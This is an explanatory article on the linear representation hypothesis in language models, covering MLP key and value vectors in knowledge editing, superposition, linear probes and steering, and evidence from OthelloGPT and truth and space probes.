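# The linear representation hypothesis and whether MLP key and value vectors decompose into semantic features

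## What are the key and value vectors in a language model?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a neural network represents properties of its input, such as "is a person" or "is in France", as directions in the space of its internal activations. Most of the debate concerns large language models, which take in a text and output a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers also use the hypothesis in knowledge editing, where they try to change one fact in a trained model by changing a few of its weights. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) uses the hypothesis to justify splitting two vectors inside the model, the "key" and the "value", into parts that matter for the edited fact and parts that do not.

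Park and colleagues use the example "Chrome was developed by Google". A model that has learned this fact gives "Google" a high probability after the prompt "Chrome was developed by". "Chrome" reaches the model split into tokens, the last of which is "rome", and the key and value that matter for editing come from that last token.

### One token through one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which hold one vector for each token. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the "residual stream". Llama 3 8B, one of the models that Park and colleagues edit, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

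Each layer has two parts. Attention comes first and moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a set of weights over the current token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of their vectors after a linear transformation, and adds the result to the current token's stream. That is how the vector at "rome" can pick up the piece before it and come to represent a browser, with no trace of the Italian capital. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or "feed-forward network" in many papers) takes the updated vector at that one token, transforms it and adds its output back. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps as

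x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so text after "Chrome" can't affect the vectors at "rome". They are the same whether the prompt continues "was developed by" or "was first released in".

### Inside the MLP

Let h be the residual stream at one token, after a normalisation step that rescales it. In its simplest form the MLP is

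k = σ(W_up h)

v = W_down k

The matrix W_up expands h into a longer vector, which has 14,336 entries in Llama 3 8B. Then σ applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. A common simple choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The editing literature calls the result, k, the key vector. W_down maps k to the value vector v, which is the same size as the residual stream. The two matrices stay fixed after training, while h, k and v vary from token to token.

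Each hidden unit of the MLP is called a neuron, and its entry in k is its activation. (The plural "activations" often means any vectors that a network computes while it runs.) A neuron's activation depends on a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

A toy MLP with a two-dimensional residual stream and three neurons shows the whole computation. Suppose h = (2, 1), and the rows of W_up are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The dot products of h with these rows are 2, 1 and −1. ReLU turns the last into zero, so k = (2, 1, 0). If the columns of W_down are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (3, 0), then

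v = 2·(1, 1) + 1·(0, 1) + 0·(3, 0) = (2, 3)

The same holds at any size. Writing dᵢ for column i of W_down,

v = k₁d₁ + k₂d₂ + … + kₙdₙ

An MLP's output is always a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, and the entries of k are the weights.

Current models mostly use a gated version:

k = SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h)

v = W_down k

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Shazeer (2020) tested this form, called SwiGLU, and several others in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. SwiGLU needs three weight matrices where the older MLP had two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. After 524,288 training steps, the SwiGLU model had a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain, attributing it to "divine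 benevolence". According to *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), SwiGLU is now the most widely adopted gated form, and Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all use it. The Llama-style test models in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) use it too. SwiGLU changes only how k is computed, so v = W_down k is still a weighted sum of the columns of W_down.

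Gating changes the values an activation can take. Each neuron now has two vectors of input weights, one for the gate and one for the other branch. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that the product can be strongly negative. If the gate's dot product is 2 and the other is −1, the activation is about −1.76, and the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector from the residual stream. A ReLU neuron can only add a multiple of its vector or do nothing. Exact zeros also become rare, though most entries of k remain small. When Liu and colleagues kept only the largest 30% of entries, perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested.

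Many recent models replace the single MLP in a layer with several, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. According to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts per module and runs nine at a time. A token in such a model has a separate key vector in each expert that runs. Park and colleagues use models with one MLP per layer, so in their work "the key at this token in this layer" refers to a single vector.

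### Two meanings of "key" and "value"

Two lines of research use "key vector" and "value vector" to mean different things, and because they cite each other, the two meanings are easy to confuse.

The older use comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). A key and a value are weights of one neuron, and they stay the same for every input. The key is the neuron's row of W_up. It works as a pattern detector, so the better h matches it, the larger the activation. The value is the neuron's column of W_down, which the neuron adds when it fires. Each layer in the model they studied has 4,096 neurons, and therefore 4,096 keys and 4,096 values.

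Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the whole matrix W_down as a single memory that maps one vector to another, which they note differs from Geva and colleagues' neuron-by-neuron view. Their key is the full vector of hidden activations at one token. To get the key for a subject such as "Chrome", they run the model on short texts that end in the subject, record this vector at the subject's last token, and average over 50 random prefixes so that the result does not depend on one context. The value is the output of W_down for that key. Later editing methods, including the one in *SUIT*, use the terms the same way.

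| Object | Length in Llama 3 8B | Depends on the input? | Name in Geva and colleagues | Name in the editing literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron input weights (row of W_up; with gating, also a row of W_gate) | 4,096 per row | No | Key | (no special name) |
| Neuron output vector (column of W_down) | 4,096 | No | Value | (no special name) |
| All hidden activations at one token, k | 14,336 | Yes | Memory coefficients | Key |
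| Output of the MLP at one token, v | 4,096 | Yes | Layer output | Value |

"Neuron input weights" and "neuron output vector" are clearer names for Geva and colleagues' pair, and they leave "key vector" and "value vector" free for k and v. Attention also has keys and values, which are unrelated to either pair.

A value vector in the editing sense is a weighted sum of all the value vectors in Geva and colleagues' sense, with the entries of the key vector as the weights. At "rome", each active neuron contributes a multiple of its fixed output vector, and v is the total. Findings about individual neurons are therefore relevant to k and v, but only through a sum with thousands of terms. Even if one neuron has a clear meaning, the whole vector may not have one, and the sum can carry information that no single term does.

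Editing papers also differ on what the key vector encodes. Park and colleagues say it encodes the subject alone, while *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as encoding the subject together with the relation ("was developed by"). The second description can't be literally right when a sentence starts with its subject and the key comes from the subject's last token, because the model has not yet processed the relation at that point.

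### Directions, projections and subspaces

The idea that a key vector has "parts" relies on a little geometry, which the toy vector k = (2, 1, 0) illustrates.

A direction is a vector of length one, such as u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product of k = (2, 1, 0) with u is 2·0.6 + 1·0.8 = 2, which measures how far k extends along u. Gerstner and Schütze call a direction "present" in a vector when this number is well above zero. The projection of k onto u is the part of k that lies along u, 2·u = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting it from k leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is orthogonal to u, meaning at right angles to it, because their dot product is zero.

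A subspace is the set of all vectors one can make by scaling and adding a given set of directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two different directions give a plane unless they are exact opposites. Projecting a vector onto a subspace finds the nearest vector inside it. If the columns of a matrix U are orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of k is UUᵀk, and k − UUᵀk is the part of k outside the subspace. For example, projecting the toy k onto the plane of the first and third axes removes the second neuron's activation and gives (2, 0, 0). Park and colleagues use the same operation, with a subspace they compute from data, to separate what is particular to one subject from what many subjects share.

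### What a decomposition shows

In Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), *Toy Models of Superposition*, a representation is linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. To decompose the key vector for "Chrome" into features would be to write it as something like

k = a·(direction for "proper noun") + b·(direction for "web browser") + c·(direction particular to Chrome) + …

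Park and colleagues suppose that k has roughly this make-up. But the fact that such an equation holds is no evidence for it. The toy key vector has these two decompositions, among others:

(2, 1, 0) = 2·(1, 0, 0) + 1·(0, 1, 0)

(2, 1, 0) = 2·(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1·(0.8, −0.6, 0)

Both decompositions are exact and use orthogonal directions with the same coefficients. Nothing in k favours one over the other. If the directions don't have to be orthogonal, k can be split using any vector a, because k = a + (k − a). For example, we could call a = (7, −4, 100) the "Google part" and the remaining (−5, 5, −100) the "everything else part", and the two would still sum to k.

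The value vector can also be split in many ways, because W_down is linear and any split of k therefore splits v. In the toy example, splitting k into its projection onto u and the remainder splits v = (2, 3) into (1.2, 2.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The two pieces of k are orthogonal but the two pieces of v are not, so pieces that are orthogonal before W_down can overlap after it. The remainder of k also gives the second neuron an activation of −0.6, which a ReLU neuron never produces, so a piece of a key vector is not necessarily a state the model can be in.

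Fixing a list of allowed directions in advance does not fully determine the decomposition. If the list has exactly as many independent directions as the space has dimensions, the coefficients are unique, but they depend on which list was chosen. If it has more, as superposition (storing more features than there are dimensions) would require, the coefficients are no longer unique. If the list includes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and u, the toy k equals both 2·(1, 0, 0) + 1·(0, 1, 0) and 1.25·(1, 0, 0) + 1.25·u. Both versions have two terms, so preferring the fewest terms does not decide between them.

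The neurons are a natural candidate for the list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no set of axes is special there. The key vector lacks this symmetry because σ acts on each entry separately, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. Splitting k by neuron therefore reflects how the model computes, but it doesn't guarantee that the pieces mean anything. Suppose the real features were the two directions in the second decomposition above, u and (0.8, −0.6, 0). The first neuron's activation would then be 0.6 times the first feature plus 0.8 times the second, so the neuron would respond to both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of rotation to argue that neurons that respond to several features do not by themselves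 show that a network has more features than dimensions.

Algebra alone does not distinguish features from mixtures of features. In an example from Elhage, Hume and colleagues, "cat" and "car" look like two features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" look like mixtures, although either pair can be built from the other. They also ask that the meaning of one feature not depend on the values of the others. This condition concerns how the model behaves over many inputs, so it cannot be tested on a single vector. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength. The weakest is that a property is present in the activations. The strongest is that a feature explains part of the network's computation, which requires intervening on the feature and measuring a change in behaviour. A "web browser" direction in the key for "Chrome" would have to show up for Firefox and Safari but stay weak for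 chromium the metal, and changing it would have to alter what the model outputs about browsers while leaving most other outputs unchanged.

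## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

The linear representation hypothesis grew out of an observation about single words. Language models before the transformer also gave each word an embedding, and in 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig noticed that the differences between embeddings repeat. In the recurrent networks they studied (an older design that reads text one word at a time), the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman":

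emb("queen") − emb("king") ≈ emb("woman") − emb("man")

If many pairs of masculine and feminine words differ by the same vector, adding that vector to a masculine word's embedding should give a point near the embedding of its feminine counterpart. For example, with the made-up embeddings man = (1, 0) and woman = (1, 2), the difference is (0, 2). If king = (4, 1), then "queen" should lie near (4, 1) + (0, 2) = (4, 3).

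Researchers test for such regularities with analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". They compute emb(b) − emb(a) + emb(c) and pick the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one. The score depends heavily on the test set. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same GloVe word embeddings reached 75% on one set of analogies but fell below 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark from 2016. Whether the embeddings encode relations as directions therefore depended on which relations were tested.

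The current form of the hypothesis, which covers neural network activations in general, comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues' 2022 work on superposition. A 1976 cognitive science paper had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" for a mental number line, but the phrase was rare until 2022. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

The hypothesis only requires the step from features to activations to be linear. Whether a text is about a web browser can be a very complicated function of the text, as long as the model represents the answer along one direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues think there are good reasons for networks to work this way. A neuron computes a dot product, so its output grows as the input matches its pattern more closely. A neuron in the next layer can then pick out that feature with another dot product, whereas a nonlinear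 code would take extra layers to decode. Representing features as directions may also help a model generalise, since anything a later layer does with a "plural" direction applies to every plural noun.

They were less sure what a feature is. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include the mixture "cat + car", while counting only properties that humans understand would exclude an unfamiliar chemical structure that a protein-folding model might discover. They preferred to call something a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably represent it with a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. The definition matters because a representation can be linear for one set of features and nonlinear for another. In a model trained on the board game Othello, for instance, linear probes (linear classifiers trained to read a feature from activations)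 do poorly at telling black stones from white but very well at telling the current player's stones ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours").

### Superposition: more features than dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually orthogonal directions. Llama 3 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and a model that can discuss nearly any topic presumably needs many more features than that. Superposition would let the model represent more features by giving them nearly orthogonal directions, which introduces some error.

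The smallest interesting case has five features in a plane. Give each a direction of length one and space them evenly, like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions then have a dot product of 0.31, and directions two corners apart have −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the activation vector is simply feature 1's direction. Its dot products with the five directions are

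1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

Features 2 and 5 look slightly present although they are absent. Researchers call this false signal interference. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU removes it, leaving

0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0

The next layer's weights can scale 0.69 back up to 1, so the plane has stored feature 1 without loss.

But if features 1 and 3 are active together, the dot products are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. After the same subtraction and ReLU, the readout is 0.31 for feature 2, which is inactive, and zero for all the others, including the two active features.

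Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important features as orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, so that only about 8% of inputs had two or more active features, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers called it "very unclear" how far the results carry over to real networks.

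Large models can fit far more nearly orthogonal directions than the pentagon can, because the number of such directions is enormous in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in magnitude. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard bound on random vectors. For 4,096 dimensions, the bound guarantees at least 25,000 directions whose pairwise dot products all stay below 0.1. If the limit is raised to 0.2, it guarantees more than 10¹⁷.

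### Storing a feature and reading it back

Garg and colleagues distinguish the claim that a model stores a feature linearly from the claim that a linear probe can read it, which people often treat as the same. Let z₁, …, zₘ be the strengths of m features for some text, and let x be the activation vector.

- **Linear representation:** x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where aᵢ is the representation vector of feature i.
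- **Linear accessibility:** each feature has a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·x is within a small error ε of zᵢ.

The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ can be quite different. For example, the features "cat" and "happy" might have representation vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are not orthogonal. The probe vectors (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" still read both features perfectly, because each probe has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's representation vector and 0 with the other's. If a text has both features at strength 1, then x = (2, 1) and both probes return 1.

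A perfect probe can be the wrong vector to remove when we split a vector into parts. The "cat" part of x is (1, 0), but projecting x onto the direction of the "cat" probe gives (0.5, −0.5). Subtracting that projection leaves (1.5, 1.5), which brings the "cat" reading to zero but also raises the "happy" reading from 1 to 1.5.

Linear reading requires each probe vector to be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of other features, but the representation vectors need not be nearly orthogonal to each other. Garg and colleagues construct extreme cases in which all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction, while each feature's probe vector is almost orthogonal to its own representation vector. These cases require long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to one and the error is small, each feature's probe and representation vectors nearly coincide, and different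 features are nearly orthogonal, as most people picture them.

Garg and colleagues then ask how many dimensions d it takes to store m features if at most k of them are active at once. Up to constant factors:

| How later computation reads the features | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| Any method, including nonlinear ones | k log(m/k) is enough |
| One dot product per feature | k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |

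With either linear reading or nonlinear decoding, the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so d dimensions can hold exponentially many features even with linear reading. Doubling the number of active features, k, roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding but roughly quadruples those needed for linear reading.

A probe for feature i outputs zᵢ plus an interference term zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) for every other active feature j. These terms can add up, so with k active features, each overlap bᵢ·aⱼ must be below about ε/k to guarantee a total error below ε. Random directions need about (log m)/μ² dimensions to keep overlaps below μ. Setting μ = ε/k gives on the order of k² log m dimensions for a fixed ε.

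Choosing the directions carefully instead of at random doesn't help much. If d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. There must then be so many such pairs that some feature interferes this much with at least 2k others. At least k of those shift its reading the same way, so when they are all active the error exceeds ε.

A nonlinear decoder can avoid this drawback because it estimates all the features together. The standard method, basis pursuit, finds the set of feature strengths that reproduces x exactly and has the smallest total size. It can attribute an overlap to the feature that caused it, whereas a linear probe produces a single number that could reflect either a weak signal or several small overlaps.

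Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't change the scaling, even though it made linear reading work in the pentagon. This is because if a monotonic function of bᵢ·x separates texts with a feature from texts without it, then so does a threshold on bᵢ·x. The proof doesn't cover the gated neurons in most current models, which multiply two dot products. The bounds also have to hold for every combination of k features. In practice, overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel, so a model could store more features if occasional errors are acceptable.

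### Reading, writing and the causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), the most cited formal account of the hypothesis, distinguishes three meanings of "linear representation". In the subspace sense, the differences between the vectors for paired words such as "king" and "queen" all lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read a concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector, which researchers call steering, changes that concept in the output without changing others.

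They connect the three at the last step of the model, where it turns its final vector λ(x) for a text x into probabilities. Each token y in the vocabulary has a fixed "unembedding" vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Taking the ratio for two tokens and then the logarithm gives

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king"))

If the subspace claim holds, γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector, γ̄. Then λ(x)·γ̄ measures how strongly the text x favours the feminine word in any such pair, so γ̄ works as a linear probe. One advantage over a trained probe is that γ̄ depends only on the word pairs. If the French texts in a training set were mostly about men, a probe trained on that set might partly measure whether a text is French.

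Steering adds a vector, which Park, Choe and Veitch call λ̄, to λ(x). For gender, λ̄ should raise the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without making French more likely. By the formula above, its dot product must be positive with the γ̄ for gender and zero with the γ̄ for "English to French". As with "cat" and "happy", a vector that adds one concept must be orthogonal to the vectors that measure the others. This condition applies only to concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. Gender and "English to French" qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. "English to French" and "English to Russian" do not, because a word can't be translated into both at once.

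Each concept now has two vectors, but the model's behaviour does not determine the angles between different concepts' vectors, so these angles alone are not a reliable way to compare concepts. If we multiply every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every λ(x) by the transpose of A's inverse, all output probabilities stay the same, but the angles can change. For example, if A doubles the first coordinate, the orthogonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 3 rather than 0.

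Park, Choe and Veitch therefore look for a replacement for the dot product under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. They assume that if one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on a separable one. Knowing that the word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under that assumption, and if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, they arrive at the causal inner product

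⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. The derivation leaves one free number per dimension. They choose the simplest setting and say that they have no principle for preferring it. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent recipe called whitening, which rescales the unembedding vectors so that they vary equally in all directions and then uses the ordinary dot product. The causal inner product also links the two vectors of a concept, since λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ turns a reading vector into a writing vector.

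"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether concepts correspond to directions in LLaMA-2 7B, using 27 concepts, 22 of them from the BATS analogy dataset. For each word pair, the concept's direction was estimated from the other pairs and compared with the difference between the two held-out words. Pairs aligned with their concept's direction much better than random word pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. Most concepts were also nearly orthogonal to each other under the causal inner product, and most of the exceptions were between related concepts, such as different verb forms or different language pairs.

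### How much does orthogonality show?

Near-orthogonality is weak evidence here because even random directions in thousands of dimensions are close to orthogonal, and whitening can make concept directions nearly orthogonal even when the concepts are not separable. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) found orthogonality practically everywhere, including where the theory predicts it should be absent.

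Park, Choe and Veitch compared held-out word pairs with random pairs under the same inner product, and the objection does not apply to that comparison. Its result supports the subspace claim for most of their concepts. The overlaps between related concepts are also informative, since random directions would not produce them, but the many near-zero values add little evidence.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats the hypothesis more generally, as a family of claims that differ in which changes to a representation count as only changes of description. Probe weights and steering vectors are both lists of d numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change, and converting between them requires choosing an inner product. The hypothesis itself doesn't require angles or lengths, yet much of the usual evidence consists of cosine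 similarities.

Their argument applies to the key vectors of an MLP. Multiplying one neuron's row of W_up by 10 and dividing its column of W_down by 10 leaves the MLP's output the same for every input, but it makes that neuron's entry in every key vector ten times larger and changes the angles between key vectors. Two parts of a key that are orthogonal under one set of weights may not be orthogonal under another set that computes the same function. Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one set of weights, whose geometry is a real fact about that model. They ask anyone who claims more than this to show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

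Park, Choe and Veitch's theorems don't help with key vectors either, because they rely on the formula that turns λ(x) into probabilities and so cover only the final vector. Park, Choe and Veitch state explicitly that they do not address intermediate layers. A 2025 follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the account to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", but its theory has the same restriction. Most of the experiments that find clear linear features, however, use middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

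### All features, or only some?

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two forms of the claim that neural networks represent features as directions. The weak form holds that some or many of the features a network uses have their own directions, and the strong form holds that all or the vast majority do. Smith considers the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because finding many linear features is little evidence that a network has no other kind. Researchers mostly find linear features with methods that look for them, and these methods may miss other kinds.

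A model may also store knowledge without having a direction for it. Smith takes an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work on tacit knowledge, in which a system can play chess legally without an internal statement of how knights move if the rule is implicit in the many small computations that choose its moves. Likewise, a model could correctly complete "Chrome was developed by" without a "developed by Google" direction in the key vector, because the association might exist only in how W_down transforms that key.

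Smith also distinguishes the strong form from the assumption that every direction has a meaning people can understand. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and a direction in a network might represent something similar. The counter would be a linear feature, but nobody could identify it by looking at which texts activate it.

Splitting a whole key vector into meaningful parts requires something close to the strong form of the hypothesis, at least for that vector. If only some features have directions, the key is the sum of their contributions and a remainder that can't be described in terms of feature directions, and any split of the whole key has to include that remainder.

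### A version that could turn out false

If the strong form means literally all features, one clear counterexample refutes it, and researchers have found several, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak form is much harder to refute because, as Lee and colleagues point out, its defenders can always answer that the counterexample wasn't one of the "some" features. Confirming the weak form in general is no easier. A result about one feature does not carry over to another, and results for one model may not hold for the next. Two papers may also use the same name for different features. For example, one study of "gender" turns "king" into "queen", while another looks at biased sentences about nurses. Many papers still cite the hypothesis as the reason for using linear methods without checking whether it holds in their own setting.

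Lee and colleagues would replace the general question with specific ones. A claim should name a model, a location inside it, a feature and a distribution of texts, D. It should also say which of two things it asserts. A claim about formation says that the feature is linearly readable. If r(x) is the vector at the chosen location and f(x) is the true value of the feature, there must be a matrix W and a vector b such that

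average over texts x from D of loss(W r(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

where the loss measures the probe's error and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. A claim about use adds that the model relies on this representation, so that a specified change to r(x) produces the matching change in the output. Probes test formation, and interventions such as steering test use. A feature can pass the first test and fail the second, because a model may carry information that it never uses.

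For "Chrome", a formation claim could be that in Llama 3 8B, a linear classifier on the key vector at the subject's last token in layer 5 separates browsers from other software with at most 5% errors on a given kind of prompt. This claim could be false, and an afternoon's work would probably be enough to find out. The errors should be counted only on new prompts, because a key vector is long enough for a linear classifier to fit almost any labelling of a thousand examples. The intervention on a "web browser" direction described earlier would test the corresponding claim about use.

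Formation is what Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility. It requires a probe vector and does not establish whether the key is a sum of feature vectors. A classifier that passes the test would show that the key for "Chrome" contains information about browsers, but would not identify which part of the key represents them. Identifying that part requires the representation vector. As the "cat" and "happy" example shows, a wrong choice of vector would be detectable because removing it would also disturb other features.

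## What evidence shows that language models represent features as directions?

The best-known evidence dates from 2022 to 2024 and comes from models that are small or old by today's standards. Some of it shows only that a linear probe can read a feature. The rest comes from interventions, in which researchers change a direction and check whether the output changes. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how reliable such interventions are.

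### Reading a game board

The clearest case is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello instead of natural language. It has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, and it learned only to predict legal moves from the moves so far, without being given the rules or the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could recover the position of every stone from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly. This looked like evidence against linear representation.

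In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but changed its labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on a network with random weights | – | 34–37% |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62–75% |
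| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63–99% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

With the new labels, the linear probe reached 99% accuracy by layer 4. The random network controls for the possibility that the probe itself computes the board state from the raw moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported almost identical accuracies for "mine" and "yours" at every layer.

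Linear probes do poorly on the old black-and-white labels because they would have to combine whose turn it is with whether a stone is "mine" or "yours". A stone is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and a linear probe can't compute this kind of either-or. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 74% over a full game, since a little under half the squares are empty on average. The linear black-and-white probes levelled off at almost exactly that accuracy.

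### Reading places, dates and truth

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, historical figures and creative works through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and fitted a linear regression to predict the place's coordinates or the date. On a dataset of 39,585 places around the world, these linear probes explained 88% of the variation in coordinates for places not used to fit them in the 7B model and 91% in the 70B model. For locations within New York City, they explained only 22% and 36%. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better on the worldwide dataset (90% and 93%), so the linear probes recovered most of the location information that the nonlinear probes could.

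But the map could come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model has a direction for each country and none for latitude. A probe that weights each country's direction by that country's latitude would put every French town in the middle of France and still score well. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random guessing scores 0.5. In the 70B model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes got the relative position of missing countries right but not the absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, because a hierarchy of regional features could give the same result. Leaving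 out a whole decade had less effect on probes for the dates of songs, films and books, raising the error only from 0.105 to 0.122.

The truth of a statement is less directly visible in its text. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) read the residual stream of Llama 2 models at the punctuation that ends simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish vocabulary (at layer 15 in the 13B model). In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers distinguished correct Spanish translations from wrong ones with over 95% accuracy, so the direction they found is not specific to numbers.

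True statements also tend to be more probable text, so the probes might have been detecting probability rather than truth. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge. For example, the 70B model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", although "France" makes the statement false. The truth probes must therefore detect something beyond probability. The experiment doesn't distinguish truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed", because all the statements were uncontroversial.

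### An accurate probe can find the wrong direction

Probing tests whether a feature can be read from a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark showed that the two can differ greatly. They trained some probes by logistic regression, the standard method, and made others by subtracting the average activation of false statements from that of true ones. Both kinds were about equally accurate on the Spanish translations. They then asked the models to label translations as true or false, and either added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements or subtracted it from those for true ones. A score of 0 means this had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it had labelled true ones, or the reverse.

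| Training text | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

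In the 13B model, the difference of means had several times the effect of logistic regression. The earlier example of "cat" and "happy" shows why this can happen. "Cat" had the representation vector (1, 0) but the probe vector (1, −1). Logistic regression is trained to find a good probe vector, whereas the difference between the average activations for texts with and without cats is the representation vector, provided both groups are equally happy. Adding (1, 0) to an activation changes only the "cat" reading, while adding (1, −1) also lowers the "happy" reading by 1.

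In the last row of the table, a direction computed from text with no facts in it still changed the models' judgments, in some cases nearly as much as the truth directions did. This complicates the truth interpretation. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish translations, so pushing activations towards "likely" may have been enough to change the judgments there. An intervention can show that a direction affects the output without showing what the direction represents.

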